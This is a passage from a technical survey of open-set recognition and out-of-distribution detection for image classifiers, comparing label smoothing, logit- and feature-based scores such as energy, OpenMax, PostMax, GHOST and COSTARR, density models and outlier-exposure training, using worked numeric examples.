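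*SmoothOperator*, published in October 2026, adjusts label smoothing separately for each training image. It works with methods that place features on a sphere. Their losses have one part that pulls each image towards its class and another that spreads the features out. Labels enter only the part that pulls. In the simplest of these methods, that part is

$$\frac{1}{2\tau}\sum_k y'_k \,\lVert z - \mu_k \rVert^2$$

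where $z$ is the image's position on the sphere, $\mu_k$ is the centre of class $k$ and $\tau$ is a constant. With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 91% of the weight pulls the image towards its own class centre and 1% towards each of the others. More smoothing weakens the pull towards the correct class.

Ordinary label smoothing smooths the labels of an obvious dog and a fox-like dog equally. *SmoothOperator* adjusts the smoothing for each image according to how clearly its own class stands out from the strongest competitor. It smooths the obvious dog's label heavily because that image is already well placed, and the fox-like dog's label lightly so that the loss pulls that image more firmly towards the other dogs. The known classes become more compact and move further apart.

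In tests with closely related known and unknown classes, the change generally improved four existing methods, by up to 4.7% in AUROC and other measures. Closed-set accuracy also rose, so the tests do not show that better feature placement helps independently of accuracy.

### Neural collapse and classes without examples

Compact, well-separated classes reach an extreme form in neural collapse, a pattern that features often approach late in training. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, define it by three properties:

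- All training images of a class have the same feature vector.
- That vector points in the same direction as the class's weight vector.
- The angles between classes are equal and as large as possible, so the cosine between any two classes is $-1/(K-1)$.

With two classes, the class vectors point in opposite directions. With three they are 120 degrees apart, and with ten about 96 degrees. This leaves plenty of empty space between classes where unknown images could land. The network's representation also loses all differences among training images of the same class, including details that might have helped distinguish a dog from a fox.

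In November 2026, Li and colleagues proved what happens when a network also has weight vectors for classes with no training images. In their setting, all feature and weight vectors have length 1, and the logit for class $c$ is

$$l_c(x) = \gamma\, W_c \cdot F(x) - b_c$$

with a fixed scale $\gamma$. The loss is averaged within each known class and then across the known classes. As it approaches its minimum, the known classes still reach neural collapse. The weight vectors of the empty classes all converge on one direction, at right angles to those of the known classes. No images attract the empty classes' vectors, and the known images push them all away in the same manner.

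Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with no training examples for half the classes. With binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, the average cosine between the empty classes' vectors was 1.000. With ordinary cross-entropy, it was only 0.763 in a ResNet-18 after 1,000 epochs. In both cases, these vectors were almost exactly at right angles to those of the known classes.

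The theorem describes the weight vectors of classes with no training images. It does not predict where images from unseen classes land in feature space, and the experiments included no such images. For example, if a network trained on cats and dogs also has "fox" and "wolf" classes with no training images, the weight vectors of those two classes become identical, but a photograph of a fox can still have the same features as a photograph of a dog.

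The constants $b_c$ make the empty classes even less useful for rejection. As the loss approaches its minimum, the constant for the empty classes exceeds the constant for the known classes by a growing amount. A difference of more than $2\gamma$ prevents the network from assigning any image to an empty class, because $\gamma\, W_c \cdot F(x)$ always lies between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. Empty classes therefore need training examples of some kind before they can help reject images.

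### Where the results agree and where they conflict

Researchers disagree about the effect of accuracy largely because they varied different things. Vaze and colleagues compared larger networks with smaller ones, and fully trained networks with poorly trained ones. Krumpl and colleagues kept network size fixed, and many of their recipes started from accuracy that was already good. Fuller training can improve both accuracy and detection of unseen classes up to that level, but beyond it the effect depends on the technique. Vaze and colleagues also noticed that the link between accuracy and detection was less clear at very high accuracies.

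A larger network may also reject unseen classes better without being more accurate. In a single run on CIFAR-10, Rabin and colleagues found that a ResNet-101 had a higher AUROC than the much smaller ResNet-18 (0.70 compared with 0.65), even though it was slightly less accurate (92.1% compared with 93.0%).

The choice of detector helps explain the opposite results for CutMix. CutMix can make logits less informative while moving the classes apart, which would make detection worse with the largest logit and better with a distance-based score. But the aircraft results show that distance-based detection can also get worse.

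Label smoothing is harder to explain. The largest logit improved markedly as a detection score on TinyImageNet, even though label smoothing should weaken that score if it limits the logits of known images. On the other small datasets, Vaze and colleagues got the best validation accuracy without label smoothing. In the ImageNet comparison of compressed features, label smoothing appeared only in TorchVision 2, together with MixUp, CutMix and other changes, so its contribution is unknown. Training otherwise identical networks with and without label smoothing, on small and large datasets, and scoring them by logits and by distances would show its effect on each score.

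## Scores that separate known from unknown inputs after training

Many detection scores work on a trained classifier without changing its weights. Some of these post-hoc methods use only the network's outputs, some use its features, and some combine the two. Researchers developed and tested nearly all of the methods below on images.

### Softmax, logits and energy

The three simplest scores, familiar from the experiments above, use only the logits:

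$$s_{\text{softmax}}(x) = \max_c S_c(x), \qquad s_{\text{logit}}(x) = \max_c l_c(x), \qquad s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_c e^{l_c(x)}$$

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) made the largest softmax value the standard baseline score. The paper warns that softmax values are misleading as probabilities of being correct. The largest value can still serve as a detection score because it tends to be higher for known inputs than for unknown ones.

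The table shows invented logits from a classifier for cats, dogs and trucks. The last column gives the average gap between the largest logit and the others, a newer score that *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls LogitGap.

| Image | Logits | Softmax | Largest logit | Energy | LogitGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 8, 2, 1 | 0.997 | 8 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
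| Fox | 4, −2, −3 | 0.997 | 4 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| Cat beside a dog | 8, 8, 1 | 0.50 | 8 | 8.7 | 3.5 |

The cat and the fox get the same softmax value because their logits differ by the same constant for every class. The largest logit and the energy both include that constant, so a threshold of 6 on either score accepts the cat and rejects the fox. Both scores also accept the third picture, which softmax ranks below the fox because two known classes have high logits. Like softmax, LogitGap can't separate the cat from the fox, because it ranks images by how far the largest logit is above the average. ODIN ranks images in much the same way when it divides the logits by a very large number.

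Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, explain the difference with an identity:

$$\log s_{\text{softmax}}(x) = s_{\text{logit}}(x) - s_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for known images, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the difference between known and unknown images. For example, a CIFAR-10 network gave a softmax value of 1.0 to a photograph from its own classes and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number. Their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

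Averaged over six sets of unknown images, energy reduced that network's FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised its AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919. AUROC fell on two of the sets, from 0.885 to 0.852 on textures and from 0.919 to 0.910 on house numbers. Energy probably helps most with the lowest-scoring known images, which determine FPR95, because ambiguous images like the cat beside the dog have low softmax values.

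Liu and colleagues also argue that energy follows the probability density of the inputs, so a low score indicates a rare input. Cross-entropy doesn't guarantee this, because adding the same number to all the logits of an image changes its energy by that number without changing its loss.

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) recommends using the largest logit as the score for classifiers with many classes, where similar classes often share the softmax probability. On more recent networks, the largest logit does not consistently outperform softmax. In *GHOST*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) tested ViT-H, a large vision transformer trained on ImageNet, on the unknown images of NINCO. The AUROC was 0.83 for softmax, 0.79 for the largest logit and 0.74 for energy. With DenseNet-121 and unknown photographs from OpenImage-O, a public database, it was 0.84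 for softmax and 0.88 for both the largest logit and energy. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant diseases, describes energy as an improvement on softmax that needs no extra data or tuning, but developers would have to check whether it improves on softmax in their own network.

Softmax can perform better partly because the level of the logits also varies among known images. Rabinowitz and colleagues point out in the COSTARR paper that small objects often produce small logits. A distant cat could have the same logits as the fox, 4, −2 and −3, and no score computed from the outputs could then accept the cat and reject the fox. Such scores also miss unknown classes that strongly activate the features of one known class, since their logits look like those of an ordinary known image.

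### Distances between features

Distance scores compare an image's features with those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance uses the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much training features vary around their class averages:

$$d(x) = \min_c \sqrt{\big(F(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(F(x)-\mu_c\big)}$$

A cat-or-dog network might have two independent features, muzzle length and slit pupils. The average dog has values of 4 and 0.2. Within each class, muzzle length has a standard deviation of 2 and slit pupils 0.1. A pug has features (1, 0.2) and a fox (5, 1). By ordinary distance, the fox is closer to the average dog, at 1.3 compared with 3 for the pug. The Mahalanobis distance divides each difference by that feature's standard deviation, which puts the pug at 1.5 and the fox at 8.0. The fox is farther away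 by this measure because its pupils are eight standard deviations from the dog average, although its muzzle length is ordinary for a dog.

A class average can represent its class poorly. ImageNet's "baseball" class contains both balls and pictures of games, so its average may lie between two groups of images, where there are no training images. An unknown image that lands there would be scored as close to the class. Nearest-neighbour scores avoid this by measuring the distance to the $k$-th closest training image, but they require storing features for many training images.

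Rabinowitz and colleagues found that, with ViT-H, a nearest-neighbour score reached an AUROC of 0.94 on OpenImage-O, compared with 0.82 for the largest logit. It also did better on the Easy set of ImageNet categories, at 0.86 compared with 0.75. On the Hard set, whose categories are closer to the known ones, it fell to 0.70, slightly below the largest logit at 0.71. The Easy and Hard sets both overlap with known ImageNet classes, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the score dropped just as steeply with a second network, ConvNeXtV2-H.

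This weakness is expected, because an unknown input that resembles a known class can fall inside that class's cluster. Distance scores do better on images that don't resemble any object, such as textures. COMBOOD, which combines Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances, has a published AUROC of 0.970 on textures with a ResNet-50. The newer COSTARR scored lower on textures, at 0.905, but higher on plants, at 0.931 compared with 0.871 for COMBOOD.

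### Clipping and rescaling activations

Other methods alter the features before computing a score from the logits. ReAct replaces each activation $F_j(x)$ with

$$F'_j(x) = \min\big(F_j(x),\, t\big)$$

where $t$ is a ceiling that few known activations exceed. Suppose a class gives three features a weight of 1 each. A known image with activations (2, 2, 2) has a logit of 6, and an unknown image with (0, 0, 7) has a logit of 7. With a ceiling of 3, the known logit stays at 6 and the unknown one drops to 3.

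SCALE multiplies the activations by a factor instead of clipping them. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) multiplies the logits by a factor computed from the same image's features, which is meant to be larger for known images, and then computes the energy. This method needs no access to the training data, so it suits developers who downloaded a trained network. NNGuide does need training data, because it multiplies the network's confidence by the image's similarity to its nearest neighbours among stored training examples.

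How well these methods work depends heavily on the network, as the results on different training recipes suggested. On ViT-H and NINCO, ReAct scored 0.86, compared with 0.74 for energy. SCALE scored 0.71 and NNGuide only 0.55, although both were near the top of OpenOOD, a public ranking of detection methods. On DenseNet-121, NNGuide scored 0.25, so it usually ranked unknown images above known ones.

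Clipping can't help detect an unknown class whose activations have no unusual peaks. For example, it doesn't lower the dog logit for an image of a fox that moderately activates several dog features. On the Hard set, ReAct's AUROC was 0.75 on both large networks, the same as softmax on one and 0.01 higher on the other.

### OpenMax step by step

*MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) describes OpenMax as the first method for open-set recognition with deep networks. Bendale and Boult designed OpenMax to replace softmax in a trained classifier. It measures distances between full logit vectors, on the reasoning that the logits of related classes rise together. An image of a hammerhead shark, for example, should also raise the logits for other sharks and for whales, but not the logit for baseballs.

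OpenMax first learns what is normal for each class:

1. Collect the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly, and average them for each class.
2. Measure the distance from each of these images to its class average.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution, a curve from the statistics of extreme values, to the largest distances in each class. On ImageNet, 20 distances per class worked best.

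For a new image, it then adjusts the logits:

4. Rank the classes by logit and take the top $\alpha$ of them (ten on ImageNet). For the class in place $i$, use its Weibull curve to turn the image's distance from the class average into a probability $p_i$ that the image is an outlier.
5. Multiply that class's logit by a weight that shrinks as the outlier probability grows:

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\, p_i$$

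6. Add up everything removed from the logits and make the total the logit of a new "unknown" entry.
7. Apply softmax to all the entries. Reject the image if "unknown" has the largest probability or if the largest probability is below a threshold.

(The original paper prints the complement of $p_i$ in step 5, which would penalise images close to the average. Its explanation and proof call for the version above.)

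Suppose an image has logits of 8, 2 and 1, with $\alpha = 3$ and an outlier probability of 0.9 for every class. OpenMax multiplies the logits by weights of 0.4, 0.7 and 1, which reduces them to 3.2, 1.4 and 1.0. The amounts removed, 4.8 and 0.6, add up to a logit of 5.4 for "unknown", which gives it a probability of 0.88. OpenMax therefore rejects the image, while softmax on the original logits gives the top class a probability of 0.997. If the outlier probability for the top class were 0.1, that class would keep a logit of 7.5 and a probability of 0.99.

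Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet with 80,000 images: 50,000 from known ImageNet classes, 15,000 from unknown ones and 15,000 "fooling" images, artificial patterns that the network confidently labelled as objects. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax did with its best threshold. Part of that gain came from the fooling images, which OpenMax was especially good at rejecting. Such patterns raise one logit without raising those of related classes, so they are far from the class average.

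Thresholding OpenMax's "unknown" probability also provably limits open space risk. However, this limit applies to the space of logits, and an image of something entirely new can still have the logits of a known class. OpenMax's designers say it will probably accept unknown classes that are fine-grained variants of known ones. Step 7 therefore keeps the ordinary threshold as well.

Later researchers found the tail of the distribution hard to fit, because a few mislabelled training images can dominate when the fit uses only 20 distances. MetaMax models the logits directly, without class averages or distances, and Lyu and colleagues report better results than with OpenMax. In 2024, the PostMax paper left OpenMax out of its comparisons because OpenMax did much worse than simpler scores.

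### PostMax

Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, divide the largest logit by the length of the feature vector:

$$\ell(x) = \frac{\max_c l_c(x)}{\lVert F(x) \rVert}$$

They then fit a generalised Pareto distribution, another curve from extreme-value statistics, to this ratio on correctly classified training images. The curve turns a new image's ratio into a probability. Because the curve never decreases, it cannot reverse the ranking of two images, so any gain in AUROC must come from the division. Ignoring the bias, the division removes the length of the feature vector from the logit, leaving the length of the class's weight vector and the angle between the two vectors.

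PostMax divides an image's largest logit by the length of its feature vector, on the assumption that unknown images have longer feature vectors than known ones. In ViT-H, images that belonged to one ImageNet class had an average length of 3.48, while unknown images that the network assigned to that class averaged between 5.26 and 5.92, depending on their source. The resulting ratio averaged 2.64 for the known images and 1.49 to 1.84 for the unknown ones.

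When the assumption fails, dividing the logit by the length makes known and unknown images harder to separate. A known image with a logit of 8 and a length of 4 has a ratio of 2, but an unknown image with a logit of 4 and a length of 1.5 has a higher ratio, 2.67. PostMax therefore misses unknown classes that activate a known class's features weakly but in the usual proportions.

On two large ImageNet networks and seven sets of unknown images, PostMax raised AUROC over the largest logit by 0.03 to 0.15. Cruz and colleagues also set each threshold using the Easy categories and then tested it on the Hard ones. On Hiera-H, PostMax handled 63.4% of images correctly, compared with 58.3% for the largest logit and 67.3% for softmax. PostMax ranked images from the same unknown classes better than softmax did, with an AUROC of 0.77 compared with 0.73, but its threshold from the easier unknowns didn't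 carry over to the harder ones.

### GHOST and COSTARR

GHOST compares each feature with its usual range in the predicted class. For every class it stores the average $\mu_{c,j}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{c,j}$ of each feature over the correctly classified training images. If $m$ is the predicted class, the score is

$$s_{\text{GHOST}}(x) = \frac{l_m(x)}{\sum_j |F_j(x) - \mu_{m,j}| \,/\, \sigma_{m,j}}$$

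Suppose the pug and the fox have dog logits of 4 and 6, so the largest logit ranks the fox higher. The pug deviates by 1.5 standard deviations in muzzle length and not at all in its pupils, so its GHOST score is 4/1.5, or 2.7. The fox deviates by 0.5 in muzzle length and 8 in its pupils, so its score is 6/8.5, or 0.7. Unusually long and unusually short feature vectors both increase the denominator, so GHOST doesn't rely on PostMax's assumption. Unlike the usual Mahalanobis distance, GHOST uses separate standard deviations for each class, but it ignores correlations between features.

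GHOST stands for "Gaussian Hypothesis Open-Set Technique", because its designers assume that each feature follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, within each class. They tested this for every pairing of feature and class, 1.28 million in ViT-H, and rejected it for 2.8% of them, which they consider consistent with chance. But they used a correction that should make even one false rejection unlikely, so if it covered all the tests together, tens of thousands of rejections mean that some features aren't Gaussian. The formula still works for those features, since it needs only averages and standard deviations.

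On ViT-H and ConvNeXtV2-H, GHOST's AUROC was 0.07 to 0.13 higher than the largest logit's across four sets of unknown images. On DenseNet-121, where the test rejected 8.3% of the bell curves, it was 0.03 higher on NINCO and 0.02 lower on the Easy set. It is unclear whether the rejected curves caused this weaker result, because DenseNet-121 was also the least accurate of the four networks.

GHOST also performs more evenly across the known classes. A detector that uses one threshold for all classes may reject most images of one class and hardly any of another. Rabinowitz and colleagues used a threshold that accepted 10% of NINCO's unknown images and calculated the share of each known class that ViT-H accepted and labelled correctly. The standard deviation of these shares was 21% of their average with GHOST and 50% with the largest logit.

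COSTARR grew out of the attenuation hypothesis, the idea that small weights hide useful features. It joins the raw features $F$ and the weighted features $H_m$ into one vector $C_m$ and compares that with the average $\bar{C}_m$ for the predicted class:

$$s_{\text{COSTARR}}(x) = \lambda(x) \cdot \frac{1 + \cos\angle\big(C_m(x),\, \bar{C}_m\big)}{2}$$

Here $\lambda(x)$ is the largest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 using the range found in training. If two images both have $\lambda = 0.8$ but cosines of 0.8 and 0.2, their scores are 0.72 and 0.48. Lengthening a feature vector changes $\lambda$ but not the cosine.

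Rabinowitz and colleagues interpret the COSTARR score as an estimate of the probability that an image belongs to a known class and was labeled correctly. This assumes that the rescaled logit approximates the probability of the label and that the classifier is usually right about known images. When the classifier is wrong, COSTARR compares the image with the average of the wrong class and tends to reject it, which may be useful in practice. Across five networks and four sets of unknown images, COSTARR's AUROC was 0.04 to 0.19 higher than the largest logit's.

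The table gives AUROCs on NINCO. The GHOST column comes from the GHOST paper, and the other columns come from the COSTARR experiments, which did not include GHOST.

| Network | Softmax | Largest logit | PostMax | COSTARR | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.82 | Not tested |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| ViT-H | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
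| Hiera-H | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.91 | Not tested |

GHOST and COSTARR perform almost equally well on the two networks where both were tested. The gains over softmax, the stronger baseline here, are smaller than the headline gains over the largest logit. PostMax did worse than both baselines on ResNet-50, which is consistent with the objection that its assumption about feature length does not hold for every network.

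Both newer methods still miss unknown classes whose features match the usual pattern of a known class. GHOST's AUROC on ViT-H fell from 0.91 on NINCO to 0.81 on the Hard set. Unknowns are harder to detect when they resemble a varied known class, because the class's large standard deviations make every normalized deviation smaller. GHOST may also reject a few known images that lie very far from their class average, probably because they belong to a distinct subgroup such as the baseball games.

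### Density models

Every score so far relies on a network trained to tell known classes apart. Modelling the inputs themselves seems more direct. A detector could reject any image with a low likelihood, meaning that the image is improbable under a generative model such as Glow.

Deep generative models can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, describe two well-known cases. Models trained on photographs of clothing assign higher likelihoods to handwritten digits, and models trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher likelihoods to house numbers. In these cases, rejecting images with low likelihoods works worse than guessing. The unknown classes that this method misses tend to have smooth, simple images.

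One explanation is that the most probable input need not be a typical one. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. But so many sequences have about 75 heads that the all-heads sequence practically never occurs. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposes rejecting inputs whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. This solved many of the difficult cases, although results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between kinds of model.

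Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the models instead. The true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs should contain no house numbers, so a correct model would give them a likelihood of zero. They show that a tiny error can reverse the ranking. If there are a million equally probable familiar images and 10,000 unfamiliar ones, a model that wrongly moves 1% of the probability to the unfamiliar group gives each unfamiliar image a probability of 0.000001 and each familiar image 0.00000099. The model still generates familiar images 99% of the time, but it rates every unfamiliar image as more probable than any familiar one.

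They also consider the typical set an arbitrary boundary. In the coin example, replacing one sequence containing 75 heads with the all-heads sequence keeps the set the same size but raises its total probability. They argue that checking for unusually high likelihoods helps because it compensates for the model's mistakes.

Density models can also be trained on a classifier's features instead of pixels. *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* (Shao, Song and Ermon, 2020) found that classification errors tended to occur where the features had a low probability, and used this to detect both misclassified and unfamiliar inputs. Such a detector can't separate classes if the classifier gives them the same features.

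### No guarantee without assumptions about the unknowns

A perfect density model would not solve the problem in general. Zhang and colleagues prove that every detection score fails completely on some distribution of unknown inputs, even if it uses exact knowledge of the known distribution $P$. For any score $s$ there is a different distribution $Q$ such that, at every threshold $\theta$,

$$\Pr_{x \sim Q}\big(s(x) \geq \theta\big) = \Pr_{x \sim P}\big(s(x) \geq \theta\big)$$

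The detector then accepts unknown inputs at the same rate as known ones, and its AUROC is 0.5. This requires only that different inputs can share a score, which is hard to avoid when a single number summarises thousands of pixels.

The proof constructs $Q$ by drawing a known input and replacing it with another that has the same score. The replacement is chosen from the candidates with different probabilities than under $P$. This changes the distribution of the inputs but leaves the distribution of their scores unchanged.

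For example, known inputs might form a round Gaussian cloud around the origin of a plane, where density depends only on distance from the origin. Moving every point to the diagonal line without changing that distance, so that (3, 4) becomes about (3.5, 3.5), turns the cloud into a line but leaves the distribution of densities under $P$ unchanged. A density score therefore can't distinguish the line from the cloud.

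The theorem rules out a score that works for all unknowns. Combining existing scores doesn't avoid this, because the combination is itself a score. Useful detectors are still possible, since the theorem concerns the worst case for each score, and the $Q$ it constructs need not resemble any real class. For example, a score based on the difference between a point's two coordinates can detect the points on the diagonal, because their coordinates are always equal and those of known points usually differ. But this score cannot detect a copy of the original cloud shifted ten units along both axes, which the density score would reject almost every time.

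## Training with stand-ins for the unknown classes

Post-hoc scores use the features that ordinary training produces. Developers can also change the training itself by showing the network stand-ins for unknown classes and penalising it for classifying them as known. These stand-ins, also called negatives or auxiliary outliers, can be photographs of other things, generated examples, blends of known classes, or odd examples from the known classes themselves. Since nobody knows which unknown classes will appear, the approach depends on whether a network that rejects its stand-ins also rejects other unknowns. Most of the evidence comes from images.

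### An even spread as the target

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned trained classifiers on known examples and outliers together. For each outlier $x'$, the loss compares the softmax values with an even spread over the $K$ known classes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[-\log S_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c}\log S_c(x')\Big]$$

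The constant $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text. The entropic open-set loss of Dhamija and colleagues uses the same term for its negatives but weights each negative the same as a known image.

Suppose the skin classifier with three diagnoses is trained with a photograph of a wart as a stand-in, and gives it the same softmax values as the eczema in the earlier example: 0.11 for melanoma, 0.07 for mole and 0.82 for basal cell carcinoma. The target for each is one third. The loss is 1.70, and its minimum is $\log 3$, or 1.10. The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is the softmax value minus the target: −0.22, −0.27 and 0.49. A training step therefore lowers the carcinoma logit and raises the other two. With enough steps, the largest softmax value approaches 0.33, which is below almost any rejection threshold.

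Outlier exposure made the largest softmax value a better detection score on every dataset that Hendrycks and colleagues tried, as measured by AUROC averaged over several sets of unknown inputs.

| Known data | Stand-ins | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | The same | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| TinyImageNet | Other ImageNet categories | 0.649 | 0.922 |
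| Places365, photographs of scenes | Other ImageNet categories | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Wikipedia sentences | 0.827 | 0.977 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | Wikipedia sentences | 0.616 | 0.893 |

The unknown images came from datasets that the networks had not trained on, but some of the classes in those datasets may not have been new to the networks. Hendrycks and colleagues removed only the images in the web collection that also appear in CIFAR, and a collection that large probably includes other images of many of the scenes and objects in the tests.

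Dhamija and colleagues also looked at what the loss does to the features. If the last layer has no biases, a feature vector of zero gives equal logits, which is exactly what the entropic loss rewards. Their Objectosphere loss pushes in this direction outright. To the entropic loss it adds a multiple of

$$\max\big(\xi - \lVert F(x)\rVert,\, 0\big)^2 \ \text{ for known images}, \qquad \lVert F(x)\rVert^2 \ \text{ for stand-ins}$$

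With $\xi = 10$, a known image whose feature vector has length 7 adds 9 to this penalty, and so does a stand-in whose feature vector has length 3. A known image whose feature vector is longer than 10 adds nothing.

In an experiment by Dhamija and colleagues with digits as known classes and letters as stand-ins, ordinary training gave feature vectors an average length of 95 for digits and 32 for the unknown Devanagari characters. With the Objectosphere loss, the averages were 77 and 2. At a threshold that accepted 1% of the Devanagari characters, the ordinary network accepted and correctly labelled only 7.8% of the digits. The figure was 75.3% for a network with an extra "none" class, 95.8% with the entropic loss and 96.6% with the Objectosphere loss. Dhamija's team suggests that a "none" class does worse because it has to collect all unknowns in one region of feature space, even those that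 resemble a known class.

The gains were smaller on photographs. One experiment used CIFAR-10 as the known classes and half of CIFAR-100's broad groups as stand-ins. When the unknowns came from the other half of CIFAR-100, the entropic loss raised the share of correctly accepted known images from 23.4% to 35.0%, again with 1% of the unknowns accepted. The share fell from 46.0% to 42.8% when the unknowns were images of house numbers.

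### Generated images and features

Developers who generate stand-ins don't have to search for suitable outliers. The crudest stand-ins are known images distorted with noise. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier with these, it soon memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. They also tried a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Training on the GAN's images raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 0.881 to 0.896. Fine-tuning the same classifier on real outliers then raised AUROC to 0.972.

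Counterfactual images are a more targeted kind of stand-in, and Schlachter, Liao and Yang (2020) describe how Lawrence Neal and colleagues make them in *Deep Open Set Recognition Using Dynamic Intra-class Splitting*. An encoder turns a known image, such as a photo of a cat, into a short code that a decoder can use to rebuild the image. A search then looks for a nearby code whose decoded image gets low scores from a trained classifier. The result should look almost like a cat but not count as one, and the classifier trains on such images as an extra class. Schlachter and colleagues object that GANs tend to produce only a few kinds of image, and that it is hard to tell when to stop training the generator or searching for codes.

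Moon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Difficulty-Aware Simulator for Open Set Recognition*, found that GAN images did not challenge a classifier much. To get harder fakes, they built Copycat, a second network with the same design as the classifier. Its earlier layers learn to reproduce the classifier's features on known images, while its own classification loss keeps it from becoming an exact copy. The classifier's remaining layers then receive these near-copies of its features as fakes. Copycat's last layers aren't trained to imitate the classifier, so their output is easy to recognise as strange. A GAN supplies fakes of moderate difficulty.

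Easy and moderate fakes get the even target. A hard fake made from a cat has nearly the same features as a real cat, so an even target would contradict the training on real cats. Moon and colleagues instead apply label smoothing to hard fakes, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, which in a cat-or-dog network gives this fake a target of 0.75 for cat and 0.25 for dog. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 1, which is the even target, made detection drastically worse. They also based the threshold on the 0.75 target, setting it 0.05 lower without searching for the best value.

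In tests on CIFAR-100 with different numbers of unknown classes, the hard fakes usually helped most. With the fewest unknown classes, AUROC was 0.723 without fakes, 0.725 with easy ones, 0.737 with moderate ones and 0.766 with hard ones. But with the most unknown classes, AUROC was 0.811 with moderate fakes, 0.809 with hard ones and 0.840 with all three kinds together.

On TinyImageNet, Moon and colleagues list AUROCs of 0.586 for counterfactual images and 0.731 for their own method. Vaze and colleagues' well-trained ordinary classifier scored well above both, at 0.830, on a test with the same numbers of known and unknown classes.

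### Mixtures of known classes

A cheaper source of stand-ins is to blend two known images. Zhou, Ye and Zhan (2021), in *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition*, do this in the middle of the network. If $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the activations of a middle layer for a cat and a dog, the blend is

$$\tilde{h} = \lambda h_i + (1-\lambda) h_j$$

with $\lambda$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. The later layers process $\tilde{h}$ as if it came from an image, and its label is "unknown". Zhou and colleagues avoid blending the pixels because a mixture of two classes might then land close to a third.

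The network also gets a placeholder class, an extra output that works as a threshold adapted to each image. For known images, the loss has two terms. The first trains the network to give the correct class the highest logit, as usual. The second ignores the correct class and trains the placeholder to have the highest logit among the rest, so that it ranks second overall. Suppose an image of a cat gets logits of 8 for cat, 5 for the placeholder and 2 for dog. The network classifies it as a cat. If an image of a fox, an unknown class, gets 3, 5 and 2, the placeholder has the highest logit and the network rejects the image. The placeholder can consist of several outputs, of which only the largest counts. After training, Zhou and colleagues add a constant to the placeholder's logit, chosen so that the network still accepts 95% of known validation images.

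This method, PROSER, barely changed closed-set accuracy (92.6% on CIFAR-10, against 92.8% for a plain network). Its published AUROC with six CIFAR-10 classes known and four unknown was 0.891, far above the softmax baseline of 0.677. Moon and colleagues got 0.801 when they reran it using the same network and the same choices of known classes for every method. The idea is limited because blends of cats and dogs lie between those two classes, while foxes may not, and lorries are even less likely to.

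### Odd examples as unknowns

Schlachter and colleagues use no outside material at all. In their method, intra-class splitting, the network's own difficulties during training supply the stand-ins:

1. After each epoch, score every training image by the softmax value of its correct label, or by 0 if the network got it wrong.
2. Take a fixed share of the images with the lowest scores and relabel them "unknown" for the next epoch.
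3. Train one output layer, which has the extra class, on these labels, and a second output layer on the original ones.
4. After training, discard the second layer.

The second layer is meant to preserve what the network has learned about the atypical images. Relabelling them tightens each class's boundary around its typical members. This is a stronger intervention than in *Unleashing Mask*, where the network only forgets its atypical images.

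Schlachter and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, with six classes known and four unknown. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unknown images rejected and the share of known images labelled correctly. Their method scored 73.8%, compared with 65.0% for a plain classifier with a threshold and 52.7% for counterfactual images. On house numbers, its lead over the plain classifier was smaller, 82.6% to 78.8%.

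Training this way lowers closed-set accuracy because the network now rejects some unusual cats. Schlachter and colleagues call a slight loss tolerable. It would be less tolerable in a skin classifier, because doctors most need help with unusual melanomas. Step 1 also can't distinguish an unusual image from a mislabelled one. If someone has labelled an ordinary cat "dog" and the network predicts "cat", the image scores 0 and becomes an example of the unknown.

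### Shaping the feature space without stand-ins

Some methods try to leave room for unknown classes without showing the network any. Reciprocal points, the basis of ARPL, are the learned "not this class" points, written $P_c$ for class $c$. The further an image's features lie from the point for "not cat", the more probable "cat" becomes:

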